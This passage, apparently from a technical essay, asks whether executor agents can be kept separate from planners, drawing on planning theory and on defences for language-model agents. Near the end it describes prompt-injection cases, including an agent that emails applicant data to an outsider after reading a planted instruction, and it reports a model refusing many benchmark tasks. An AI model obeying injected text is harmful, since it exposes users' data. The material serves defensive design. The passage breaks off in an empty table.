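These theorems concern agents that pursue many goals in a world whose rules stay fixed. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), keeps the goal fixed and changes the world instead. It considers an agent that makes a single decision and must do well after any of a large set of changes to its environment, such as forcing a variable to a certain value or shifting it by some amount. The paper proves that, in almost all environments, such an agent's policies determine an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which others and how strongly. The model is exact if the agent's decisions are always optimal, and its error grows in proportion to any small shortfall from optimal.

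One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to find out how it has altered their symptoms. She has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms to judge the patients' risks well.

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and show that pursuing new goals does not require causal knowledge of this sort. Suppose presenting the badge turns on a green light and releases the lock at the same instant. To pursue any goal in an unchanged building, the robot needs to know only that both things happen when it presents the badge. If a technician disconnects the light, the robot also needs to know whether the lock depended on the light or the light on the lock, which it cannot determine from the transition probabilities.

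A plan can fail because the robot has a new goal, because it is in a new state, or because the world has changed. When the lab's manager decides that the vial belongs in the freezer, the robot has a new goal. If the badge reader dies and the state description includes the condition "reader works", the robot is in a new state but the world is unchanged, because its rules already covered a dead reader. But if someone has waxed the floor of corridor A and the state description has no condition for slippery floors, the same action in what looks like the same state now has different results, so the world has changed. Designers can treat such a change as a new state by adding a condition for it, but only if they think of it beforehand. The more unforeseen failures an executor must repair, the closer its task comes to the one that Richens and Everitt studied.

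Their theorem does not strictly apply to the robot, however, because it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a prediction. Every step the robot takes changes its position or moves the vial. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such cases but do not provide the extension. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable that matters to its objective, and an agent that copes with fewer changes may have only part of the causal model. On the other hand, they assume that the agent knows what has changed. An executor often knows only that the door did not open. This makes its task harder, so it needs at least the knowledge that an agent told of the change would need.

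### Why the good regulator theorem is not enough

People sometimes support step 3 by citing a 1970 paper by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model ..." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room, so an executor that keeps a plan on course seems to qualify.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt point out that it establishes only that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. This function may be trivial. A robot that responds to every failure by calling a technician follows such a function, because it does the same thing in every state. Even if this counts as a model of the building, nobody could learn from it where corridor B leads. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats the common criticisms that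 Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "goodness" loosely and that their proof does not clearly deliver the headline claim.

A more careful successor, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), proves that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The observer doesn't have to adopt this interpretation, and a simpler one might be more useful. The model in the interpretation also doesn't have to match the true environment. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues supports step 3 better because the examiner recovers the real world's probabilities, within a stated error.

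### An executor with one approved plan

Even so, Theorem 1 requires the agent to be competent at a whole family of goals, whereas an executor in a role-separated system may serve only one approved plan with one goal. To repair every failure of that plan, the executor needs to know which action to take in each state, but not the effects of every possible action there.

The vial problem has 256 states and four actions. A policy for the single goal "vial in fridge" specifies one action for each state, which takes 2 bits per state, or 512 bits in all. A table of which state results from each action in each state has 1,024 entries of 8 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Unless the world is regular enough for the table to have a much shorter description, the policy is too small to contain it. For example, the rule "if the reader is dead, take corridor B" is correct whether corridor B is ten metres long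 or fifty, and it contains no information about corridor C.

The bound also depends on the goal's depth. "Eventually, vial in fridge" has depth 1, and Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at that depth. (Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action needs no world model.) If the people who approve a plan require the executor to achieve the result of each of the four steps in order, the goal has depth 4. For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is then 0.43, which is hardly better than guessing.

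The environment may also violate the theorem's assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other. None of the four actions in the vial plan takes the vial back out of the fridge, and no robot can restore a vial it has dropped. The examiner's goals rely on this assumption because they repeatedly send the agent back to the same situation.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a local version of the theorem for narrower agents. It uses goals whose best chance of success depends on only one transition, such as whether a key opens a particular door. An agent that does well on these goals must encode the probability of that transition accurately, but the result doesn't show that it models the rest of the world. The experiments illustrate this with an agent in a maze of 625 cells. When a key and a door were placed at transitions that had passed the test,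 the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed it, the same agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

This picture suits an executor with one approved plan. If a robot reliably gets vials into the lab and can also handle repeated either-or goals about the badge, the keypad and the two corridors, it would have to encode how those things behave. It could still be quite wrong about the fire alarm. Lu and colleagues argue that every realistic agent has such a patchy model. They prove that if an agent follows a fixed rule from states to actions and falls short of the optimum, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent exceeds that rate. Small shortfalls compound. An agent that handles each sub-goal 99% as well as possible would succeed only about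 37% as often as the best agent on a sequence of 100 independent sub-goals. Real executors can therefore only approximate a general repairer in the full sense, and their world models will have gaps in the areas where they lack competence.

A designer cannot use such tests to show that an executor knows too little to be dangerous. Passing is evidence of knowledge, but an agent with an accurate model can still fail because it plans badly, as both Richens and colleagues and Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Lu and colleagues' test also requires the examiner to have a reliable figure for the true probability in advance.

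The general repairer of steps 1 and 2 comes closer to satisfying the premise of Theorem 1. It has to cope with changes of goal as well as broken equipment, and the loop that Nebel and Koehler describe gives it one goal after another. For such an executor, step 3 is well supported. But the premise already includes most of what opponents of role separation worry about. An agent that can reach almost any goal in any specified order, about as reliably as the best possible agent, is as capable as a planner in practice, whatever information it stores. The theorem rules out an executor that has this range but knows little about the building.

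### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Suppose a planner works out the best first action for every state of the research building and every goal, and writes the answers in a table. The robot has only this table. When its badge fails, it looks up its present state and goal and takes the listed action. An examiner could still recover the building's transition probabilities from the robot's choices, because the planner's knowledge shaped every entry.

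Anyone who can query the robot could extract the world model from the information in its table, give it to a planner, and get plans for objectives that nobody approved. Richens and colleagues see a benefit in the same possibility, because supervisors could extract a model from a capable agent whose workings they do not understand and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

The robot has a world model in the sense of step 3, but it never predicts where a corridor leads or compares one route with another. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks, so not every policy works like a table. Establishing step 4 would require showing that an executor with a broad enough range of repairs cannot work like a table.

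## Whether repair requires search while acting

According to step 4, a general repairer has to search before it acts. The robot that only looks up answers in the planner's table seems to be a counterexample, because the planner did all the searching in advance, but such a table needs an answer for every failure.

### Storing what each step needs

PLANEX, the Stanford Research Institute's executor, already worked partly from stored answers. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes its triangle table, which STRIPS built along with the plan. Each action has a column listing the conditions it adds that later actions leave in place. Each action also has a row marking the conditions it needs before it runs. An extra column on the left lists the needed conditions that come from the initial state.

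From these marks PLANEX could work out, for each step, everything that had to be true already if the plan was to succeed from that step on. Fikes and colleagues call such a set of conditions a kernel. It leaves out whatever the remaining steps will bring about themselves. The vial plan has five kernels:

| If all of these are true | the robot should |
|---|---|
| vial in fridge | stop |
| robot holds vial; open door ahead | put the vial in the fridge |
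| robot holds vial; robot at lab door; robot has badge; reader works | open the lab door with the badge |
| robot holds vial; robot at bench; robot has badge; reader works | take corridor A |
| vial on bench; robot at bench; robot has badge; reader works | pick up the vial |

After every action, PLANEX checked the kernels in this order, starting from the goal, and acted on the first one that held. If someone has propped the lab door open, the second row holds when the robot arrives, so the robot doesn't use its badge. If the vial slips out of the gripper onto the bench, only the last row holds, and the robot picks the vial up again. If the badge reader is dead, no row holds, and PLANEX would call STRIPS for a new plan.

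In a small enough world, such a table can cover every failure that has a repair. Most of the vial problem's 256 states are impossible, because neither the robot nor the vial can be in two places at once. Suppose the robot is always at the bench or the lab door, the vial is on the bench, in the gripper or in the fridge, and the door counts as open ahead only while the robot stands at it. Then 36 states remain, and the five rows cover 19 of them. In the other 17, no sequence of the plan's four actions reaches the goal. An executor with this table is therefore a general repairer for its world, even though it never compares two routes. If the robot may also use corridor B and the keypad, more failures have repairs, but the table contains none of the new ones.

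PLANEX could improvise to some extent. STRIPS replaced particular rooms and objects in a plan with variables wherever the plan would still work, so a step could read "go through some door into the target room". Fikes and colleagues give the example of a robot that finds the door between the second and third rooms of its route locked. PLANEX may then be able to fill in the variables differently and send the robot through a fourth room. To do this, it runs a small search over facts about the present state for values that make a kernel true. STRIPS had already worked out what the remaining actions would do.

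### A response for every situation

A triangle table covers only states from which some part of one plan still works. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed storing much more, with a reaction for each situation the planner anticipates. The planner is given a goal but no fixed initial state, so it can't commit to a single course of events. The environment determines which reactions the robot uses. Schoppers's planner built these universal plans automatically from descriptions of the available actions.

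The table can become too large to store or fill in, and each new goal needs another table. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. If the robot has 16 possible actions, each entry takes 4 bits and the table takes about half a megabyte. With 30 conditions, there are about a billion states and the table takes about 540 megabytes, which still fits on a phone. With 60 conditions, the table would take more than 500,000 terabytes, and a planner that filled in a million entries a second would need over 36,000 years to finish it.

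One might hope to compress the table. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued in 1989 that in general this hope fails too. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions, and asked how large an electronic circuit would have to be to compute it. The circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no signals into one. With *n* independent sensors there are 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot only has to decide whether to act or not, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. The number of different circuits with *g* gates is at most

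16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺¹,

because each gate is one of 16 types, and each gate input, as well as the final output, takes its signal from one of *g* + *n* places. There have to be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have a circuit. Solving for *g* gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million for 30. Nearly all universal plans need circuits of roughly this size, however cleverly an engineer designs them.

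Ginsberg also doubted that stored reactions would be sensible. Schoppers had illustrated his idea with a baby who wanders about knocking over a robot's blocks. Ginsberg writes that if the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he might carry both at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, depending on many details, such as whose baby it is. Locking up the baby is the same kind of repair as setting off the fire alarm to release the lab door. A robot working from a table can make such a repair only if the table already contains it.

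### Real buildings are not arbitrary

The counting argument concerns the average function, and Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that robots don't face average functions. He pointed out that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision works because real images are highly regular, and he expected the relation between what a robot sees and what it should do to be regular as well.

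Chapman demonstrated this with a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of lettered blocks. Ginsberg had used the task of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. Chapman showed Blockhead working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. A circuit of 152 gates decides what to do. It directs a simulated visual system that can keep track of a few marked points in the scene. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack to be copied, finds another block with the same letter, moves everything above that block onto the table, and puts the block in place. Then it moves up one letter and repeats. It doesn't matter which blocks are in the way, so Blockhead never represents them.

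This is a strong answer to Ginsberg's example, but Chapman supplied the procedure, and it works because a robot can always clear blocks out of the way by putting them on the table. It isn't designed to minimize the number of moves. Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* cites a proof by Selman that a universal plan that always gives the shortest solution probably cannot be small, even for blocks. Chapman also acknowledged that Pengi, an earlier program with the same architecture, worked in only one domain and could not recognize some kinds of novel situation. An executor meets such situations when a plan fails in an unforeseen way.

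Schoppers defended universal plans on similar grounds. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he calculated that in a world of *N* blocks, which has roughly *N* to the power *N* states, the size of his plans grows only in proportion to *N*³. For nine blocks, there are about 387 million states, while the plan size is 729 times a constant factor. The plans stay small because they use variables, which let one rule such as "if a block is on top of the one you need, remove it" cover every pair of blocks. In his earlier paper *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), he described universal plans as trading storage space for quicker responses.

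The two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. In his original article, he conceded that a designer could in practice prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and perhaps the vaguely likely ones. He objected to preparing for every contingency, which a general repairer that never searches would need.

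### Small or fast

Jonsson and Backstrom thought that neither side had settled the matter rigorously, so they asked what universal plans can do in the worst case. They require a universal plan to choose only actions that are possible in the current state, and to eventually reach the goal from every state from which it is reachable. A universal plan is fast if the time it takes to choose an action is polynomial in the size of the problem, and small if the memory it needs is also polynomial in that size.

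Making a universal plan only fast or only small is easy. A complete table is fast, because an executor can find its state by checking one condition after another, so 60 conditions take 60 checks. But the table is exponentially large. An executor can keep the universal plan small by storing an ordinary planner and running it before each action, using only the first step of each plan. This is extremely slow in the worst case.

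The planner in this construction has to find a shortest plan every time, or the robot may never finish. Suppose every plan starts with the robot flicking the corridor light on or off before it picks up the vial. Each plan would work if the robot carried it out to the end. But if the robot makes a new plan after every step, it will keep flicking the switch and never pick up the vial.

Jonsson and Backstrom prove that no universal plan can be both small and fast for every planning problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on NP, and most researchers believe that its levels are distinct. The proof uses the satisfiability puzzle described earlier. For each number of variables, it constructs a single set of actions and a single goal, and the initial state alone determines which clauses the puzzle contains. A small, fast universal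 plan for that goal would be a short set of instructions for quickly solving every puzzle of that size. The actions never delete a condition, and the solutions are short, so the result doesn't depend on plans of exponential length. It also covers every method of compression, including Schoppers's variables.

This theorem is the best support for step 4. As problems grow, a general repairer of modest size must sometimes compute for a very long time before it acts. A compact executor therefore can't rely on quick lookups alone, though the theorem doesn't establish that the computation consists of comparing action sequences. Like the earlier complexity results, the theorem doesn't settle the question for any one building, and it assumes that the universal plan must handle every state.

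### Preparing for small differences

Storage is far more effective if failures never change more than a few conditions. Liberatore showed that an old plan by itself may be useless after one condition changes, but also proved that every planning problem has a polynomial-size data structure for quickly deciding whether a new problem has a plan. The two problems must differ in at most a constant number of conditions in the initial state or the goal.

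A planner could prepare answers in advance for small departures from the expected state because there are few of them. In a building with 60 conditions, 60 states differ from the expected one in a single condition and 1,770 differ in two. Covering these 1,830 states before each step of a four-step plan would take 7,320 answers, compared with more than a quintillion for a table of every possible state. Allowing for three changed conditions would add 34,220 states at each step.

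Liberatore's theorem covers only yes-or-no answers, but the robot would need the repair itself, and some repairs are too long to store. The theorem also puts no limit on preparation time, which could be enormous in hard cases. In a research lab, though, most repairs are short. If the courier in the earlier example might go home, the planner can work out a plan without him before the robot sets off.

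How many conditions a failure changes depends partly on how the designer describes the building. A power cut may disable the badge reader, the keypad, the lights and the lift. This changes four conditions if the description has a separate one for each, but only one if all four follow from a single condition, "power on". Designers can add such shared conditions only for failures they have thought of.

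When there is no constant limit on the differences between the old and new problems, Liberatore shows that no stored data of polynomial size makes all the new problems quick to solve, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This holds even if the actions stay the same. A library of many old plans doesn't help either.

### Networks that learned to plan

A trained neural network has no list of situations and responses, and its designers may not have given it a search procedure. If it handles situations it never met in training, it may have learned good rules of thumb, like Blockhead's, or learned to search.

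The puzzle game Sokoban is a good test. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on ten-by-ten levels with four boxes each. The network was built from standard components and was recurrent, meaning that it carried information from one moment to the next. It learned from reward alone, with no simulator or search algorithm. After training, it solved almost all new levels of the same kind.

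The network also solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few moves before starting. A robot with a lookup table gains nothing by waiting, since the entry for its state stays the same. The improvement therefore suggested that the network was using the extra time to compute something useful, but did not show what it was computing.

Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network of the same type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the level, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the network's intended moves, and the map became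 more accurate as the network took extra time before its first move.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity directly. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added to the activity at a few squares the pattern that the probes associated with the long route. The network then usually took the long route, although the level itself had not changed. The internal plan was therefore one of the causes of its behaviour. As the network planned, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and the network revised plans that had problems. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem.

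In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network sometimes paced in circles in difficult positions, which gave it extra time to compute. The network had only about 1.29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), so it can't have memorised all of the roughly 24 trillion ways to place four boxes, four marked squares and a player inside the walls of an otherwise empty level. Their *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces part of the mechanism. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, and the network uses them to extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so that another route can take its place.

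This comes close to the definition of search in step 4. The network extends possible sequences of moves according to their effects, drops those that fail and acts on one that remains. The evidence comes from one game and closely related networks, and a network trained on an easier task might learn only rules of thumb. But a trained executor may still plan even if its designer left out a planning module.

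### When the searching happened in training

A stored repair can be just as harmful as a newly invented one. If the planner's search found that the fire alarm releases the lab door and put that into the table, the robot will set off the alarm without comparing options. However, someone can read the table before the robot uses it and remove that entry. The robot won't then rediscover the trick, because it doesn't search. Its repairs can go through the same approval as the original plan.

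There is good reason not to count an executor with a finite list of checked responses as a planner, even though a planner's work went into it. The safety argument for role separation depends on the executor being unable to devise action sequences that nobody has approved, and this executor still cannot do so. But if the list covers every state and every goal, whoever chooses the robot's goals can get a complete course of action for any of them, one lookup at a time, and nobody could have checked so many entries. For the purposes of the safety argument, that executor is a planner, even though it never searches.

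Trained networks are harder to classify because nobody can list the situations they cover. The Sokoban networks learned from reward in training, but they construct new plans in use, so they count as planners within their game. A network with only rules of thumb might still produce a route that nobody had approved in an unfamiliar building. A simple test for search is to make a network wait before acting and measure whether it performs better. Only a positive result is informative, because a network that searches quickly may finish before the extra time begins.

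## Restricting the executor to a few repair actions

The argument against role separation concerns a general repairer, but an executor does not have to be one. Suppose the robot with the vial can use only four repair actions: take corridor B from the lab door to the back door, use the keypad there, walk back to the lab door, and call a technician to mend the badge reader. If the keypad is also broken and the technicians have gone home, the robot stops and reports the failure, even though triggering the fire alarm would have let it in. The theorems about general repairers do not apply to this robot.

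But a short list of actions does not obviously make an executor less of a planner. Four actions can form more than a million ten-step sequences, and an executor that picks the best of them seems to be planning. The reply works only if a short list also limits what the executor can bring about.

### Limits that make repair easy

The hardness proofs for repair include cases where the old plan is useless, but people usually reuse a plan because they expect it to need only small changes. De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, therefore asked which limits on the changes make repair provably easy. Their repairer receives a new problem, a stored plan, that plan's starting state, and a list of actions it may add. It adds steps to get from the current state to the stored plan's starting state, carries out the stored plan, and then adds more steps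 if needed to reach the goal.

Suppose the badge reader breaks and the lab's manager also asks the robot to sign the log. The stored plan consists of the two remaining approved steps. Calling a technician restores "reader works", which puts the robot in the state where those steps start. After completing them, the robot signs the log to achieve the new goal.

De Haan and colleagues call a problem easy if it is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that some method solves it in time at most

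*f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ,

where *n* is the size of the whole problem, *k* is the quantity under a limit, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *k*. The function *f* may grow explosively, but only *k* feeds the explosion. For *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, a method that takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps needs about a million of them. A method that takes *n*ᵏ steps needs 10³⁰, and it isn't fixed-parameter tractable because *k* is in the exponent of *n*.

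They considered limits on the number of added steps, the number of different actions on the list, and how many variables and how many values appear in those actions. A variable is like a condition but can have more than two values. The robot's location, for instance, could be the bench, the lab door or the back door.

| What the designer limits | Difficulty of repair |
|---|---|
| Actions on the list | fixed-parameter tractable |
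| Variables and values | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Added steps and variables | W[1]-complete |
| Added steps | W[2]-complete |
| Added steps and values | W[2]-complete |
| Variables | W[*t*]-hard for every *t* from 1 up |
| Values | para-PSPACE-complete |

The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy that starts just above the fixed-parameter tractable problems and ends at para-PSPACE. Most researchers believe that each level is harder than the one below. If so, none of the problems in the last five rows is fixed-parameter tractable. Any combination that includes a limit on the actions remains fixed-parameter tractable.

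Limiting the number of added steps doesn't help by itself, because the robot may still choose each step from everything that anyone can do in the building. Limiting only the number of values doesn't help either, since ordinary planning with true-or-false conditions uses just two values and is already PSPACE-complete. Limiting variables and values together works because few different actions can then exist. With three true-or-false conditions, there are at most 3⁶ = 729 actions, since an action's preconditions can require each condition to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and its effects can make each condition true, make it false or leave it unchanged. In the true-or-false notation used for the vial, a designer can therefore get the same benefit by restricting which conditions the repair actions may mention, without counting actions.

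De Haan and colleagues apply their result to execution failures, suggesting that replanning is tractable when few actions are available, for example because resources are limited.

### Counting the outcomes

Their proof for a limit on actions is short. From any given state, *k* listed actions can reach at most *f*(*k*) states, for some function *f*. They do not specify *f*, but one is easy to derive. A program can therefore list all the reachable states, run the stored plan from each one that permits it, list the states the actions can reach from the results, and check whether any of them satisfies the goal.

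In this notation, an action sets the same conditions to the same values whenever it works. If the robot performs an action twice, the second performance overwrites every condition that the first one set. The final state therefore depends only on the starting state and the order in which the actions *last* took effect. For example, if the robot calls the technician, takes corridor B, calls the technician again and uses the keypad, it reaches the same state as it would without the first call.

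If *j* of the *k* actions took effect at least once, there are *k*!/(*k* − *j*)! possible orders for their last appearances, where *k*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The number of reachable states, including the starting state, is then at most

*N*(*k*) = Σ *k*!/(*k* − *j*)!, for *j* from 0 to *k*.

For four actions, this is 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65. The million sequences of ten steps lead to at most 65 outcomes, whether the building has eight conditions or 60. For ten actions the limit is about 9.9 million, which a computer can still list, and for twenty it is more than 6 × 10¹⁸. The limit depends only on *k*, as the proof requires. If the executor may also add steps after the stored plan, each of the 65 states can lead to up to 65 outcomes, which raises the limit to 4,225.

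Preconditions usually reduce the number much further. The robot with four repair actions can reach only six states, because it can be at the lab door, the closed back door or the open back door, and the badge reader can be broken or mended. It can resume the approved plan from three of these states. It resumes at step three if it is at the lab door and the reader is mended, or at step four if it is at the open back door, whether or not the reader is mended.

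Someone could inspect all these outcomes before approving the plan, even without knowing where the robot will be when the plan fails. Each order of last appearances produces the same set of changes from every starting state, so 65 sets cover every possible failure. If one of them contains "fire alarm on", the approver can strike out the action responsible.

The executor still needs to know what its four actions do, and it may compare sequences of them. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument may therefore apply to it to a limited extent. But the approver could have found in advance every outcome that the executor can find, which is what the safety case for role separation requires. Giving the executor one goal after another, as in the construction that turns a general repairer into a planner, doesn't change this.

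The count covers only end states, not how the robot reached them. Forty calls to the technician lead to the same state as one call, even though the difference matters to the technician. A designer can cap the number of steps without making the problem less tractable if the list is short. An action with two possible outcomes counts as two actions because its effects are no longer fixed. The approver sees only the conditions in the description. If none of them covers the vial's temperature, the approver cannot tell a repair that leaves the vial warm from one that keeps it cold.

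### Adding steps in the middle of a plan

The favourable results apply to an executor that adds steps before and after the part of the stored plan it reuses. De Haan and colleagues show that the results still hold if the executor may drop steps from the beginning or end of the stored plan and start the plan from any state in which the steps work. However, if it may insert steps anywhere in the plan, repair becomes W[P]-complete, which is above W[1], W[2] and the rest of that series, even when all four quantities are limited together. The proof uses a repair list with only one action.

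One repair action can be enough to give an executor many choices. Suppose a robot follows an approved plan to visit 20 doors, each of which opens only if the robot's badge is on. At each door, the plan tells the robot to switch its badge off and then try the door. The only repair action is to switch the badge on. By inserting it at some doors and not others, the robot can open any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 selections of doors. The proof replaces the doors with the inputs of a logic circuit. Choosing at most *k* inputs to switch on so that the circuit's output is true is a standard W[P]-complete problem.

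The count of outcomes is still correct when the executor adds steps in only one place, where a single action allows at most two states. In the round, approved steps produce the rest of the result, and the executor chooses which of them take effect. It can do this because, in de Haan and colleagues' notation, a step with a false precondition does nothing and the plan continues. Under the rule that Nebel and Koehler use, the round would end at the first locked door. A designer can therefore remove this freedom by making the executor stop at any step it can't carry out, and either repair that step or hand the problem back.

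### Actions with open content

What counts as one action also matters. De Haan and colleagues warn that planning systems usually build their actions from a few general operators and many objects. "Carry an object to a room" is one line on a list, but with 50 objects and 40 rooms it stands for 2,000 actions. This is harmless if few values are permitted. An action with a choice of three corridors stands for three actions, which the approver can count.

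Some actions can be used in too many ways for the designer to list. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, give the example of click(x, y), which an agent uses to operate a computer through its screen. Depending on the coordinates, it can log in, delete data or open a malicious site. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, it covers more than two million possible clicks, and the effect of each one also depends on which window is open. The derivation of 65 outcomes doesn't work for such an action, because it requires a short list of actions with fixed effects.

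Letting the executor run any command on a computer removes the limit, because a command can start a program of any length. Letting it ask a person for help can do the same. The robot's call to the technician counts as one action if it always sends the message "the reader at the lab door is broken". If the robot can write its own messages, it can ask the technician to wedge the fire door open or lend it a master key, so its repair actions include everything the technician is able and willing to do.

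Another AI system can take the technician's place. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents that each committed to a plan before reading any outside data. The first fetched job applications from a database. The second, a coordinator, passed a summary to the third and told it to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent mistook an instruction planted in the database for part of its orders, wrote it into its plan and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinator had only one way to contact the third agent, but it could put any text into the message.

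Designers can close such gaps by setting the content in advance too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an "action-selector" agent that can only pick from a list of ready-made actions. Its example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or refer them to the settings for passwords or payments. The designer may leave blanks in the ready-made actions, but each blank brings back some of the problem.

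They also describe a looser pattern in which the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance but leaves their content open. For example, an assistant might plan to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step to this plan, but it can change the body of the email to anything. A stricter design lets untrusted text contribute only a number or a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a file is an invoice. A similar rule would let the executor in the research building report only which of a dozen known faults it has met.

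### Failures that the list does not cover

A closed list of repair actions leaves some failures unrepaired. Software engineers face this problem in self-adapting systems, which monitor a running program and change it when something goes wrong. Rainbow, a framework that Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004) developed at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps repair strategies outside the program it monitors, where engineers can write them explicitly in Rainbow's own language, Stitch. *Architecture Based Self Protection* (Garlan, 2014) calls a single repair step a tactic and a decision tree of tactics a strategy. After each tactic, Rainbow observes the effect and uses it to choose the next one. For an overloaded website, a strategy might start another server, check whether pages load faster, and switch to pages without pictures if they don't.

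An engineer can read every branch of such a strategy before the system runs. But the engineer also has to think of every branch, so the strategy may be useless after an unexpected change. Kinneer, van Tonder, Garlan and colleagues study how to adapt existing strategies to such changes using stochastic search, which tries random variations and keeps the better ones. They aim to reuse whole collections of strategies, but evaluating the candidates takes a lot of computation. They therefore look for strategies that are likely to suit future situations and need little computation to evaluate.

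Searching for repair strategies that nobody has written extends the range of repairs beyond the fixed list. Such a search is planning, so whether the executor and planner stay separate depends on who runs it. If the executor runs the search and acts on the result, it has become a planner. If a separate planner runs the search and someone approves the new strategy, the executor still works from a fixed list, which is now longer.

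### What fixed plans cost language-model agents

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of such restrictions most directly in agents built on language models. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent reads. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, prevents hidden instructions from changing the agent's plan by settling the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. One language model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a program that calls the tools. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted text. That text can affect which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a branch. In the example of the robot at the lab door, the equivalent rule would let the robot take a second route only if the approved plan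 already listed it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on two benchmarks when nobody was attacking the agents. They used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which covers managing industrial equipment. MultiAgentDojo has 97 everyday tasks with email, files, bank accounts, messages and travel bookings. In both benchmarks, a coordinating agent passes work to specialised agents, and each agent writes its own program. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

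| Model | AssetOpsBench, unrestricted | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, unrestricted | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it recognised them as a security test, so its figures on that benchmark cover only the other 45. On AssetOpsBench, the average loss was 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Stronger models generally lost less, but Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 on AssetOpsBench, and most of the margins of error are between six and ten points.

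Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An unrestricted agent that finds it needs another tool can call it, whereas a CaMeL agent can call it only if the program has a branch for that case. Some failures went unnoticed. When one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the program continued with the wrong figures. Every step could still run, but the plan no longer reached the goal, and the program had no check to detect this.

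Restrictions reduce task completion much more when tasks involve unexpected obstacles. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan partway through. For instance, a website may require the agent to log in before it can pay. They tested several defences that restrict an agent's actions, again without attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

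| Restriction | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
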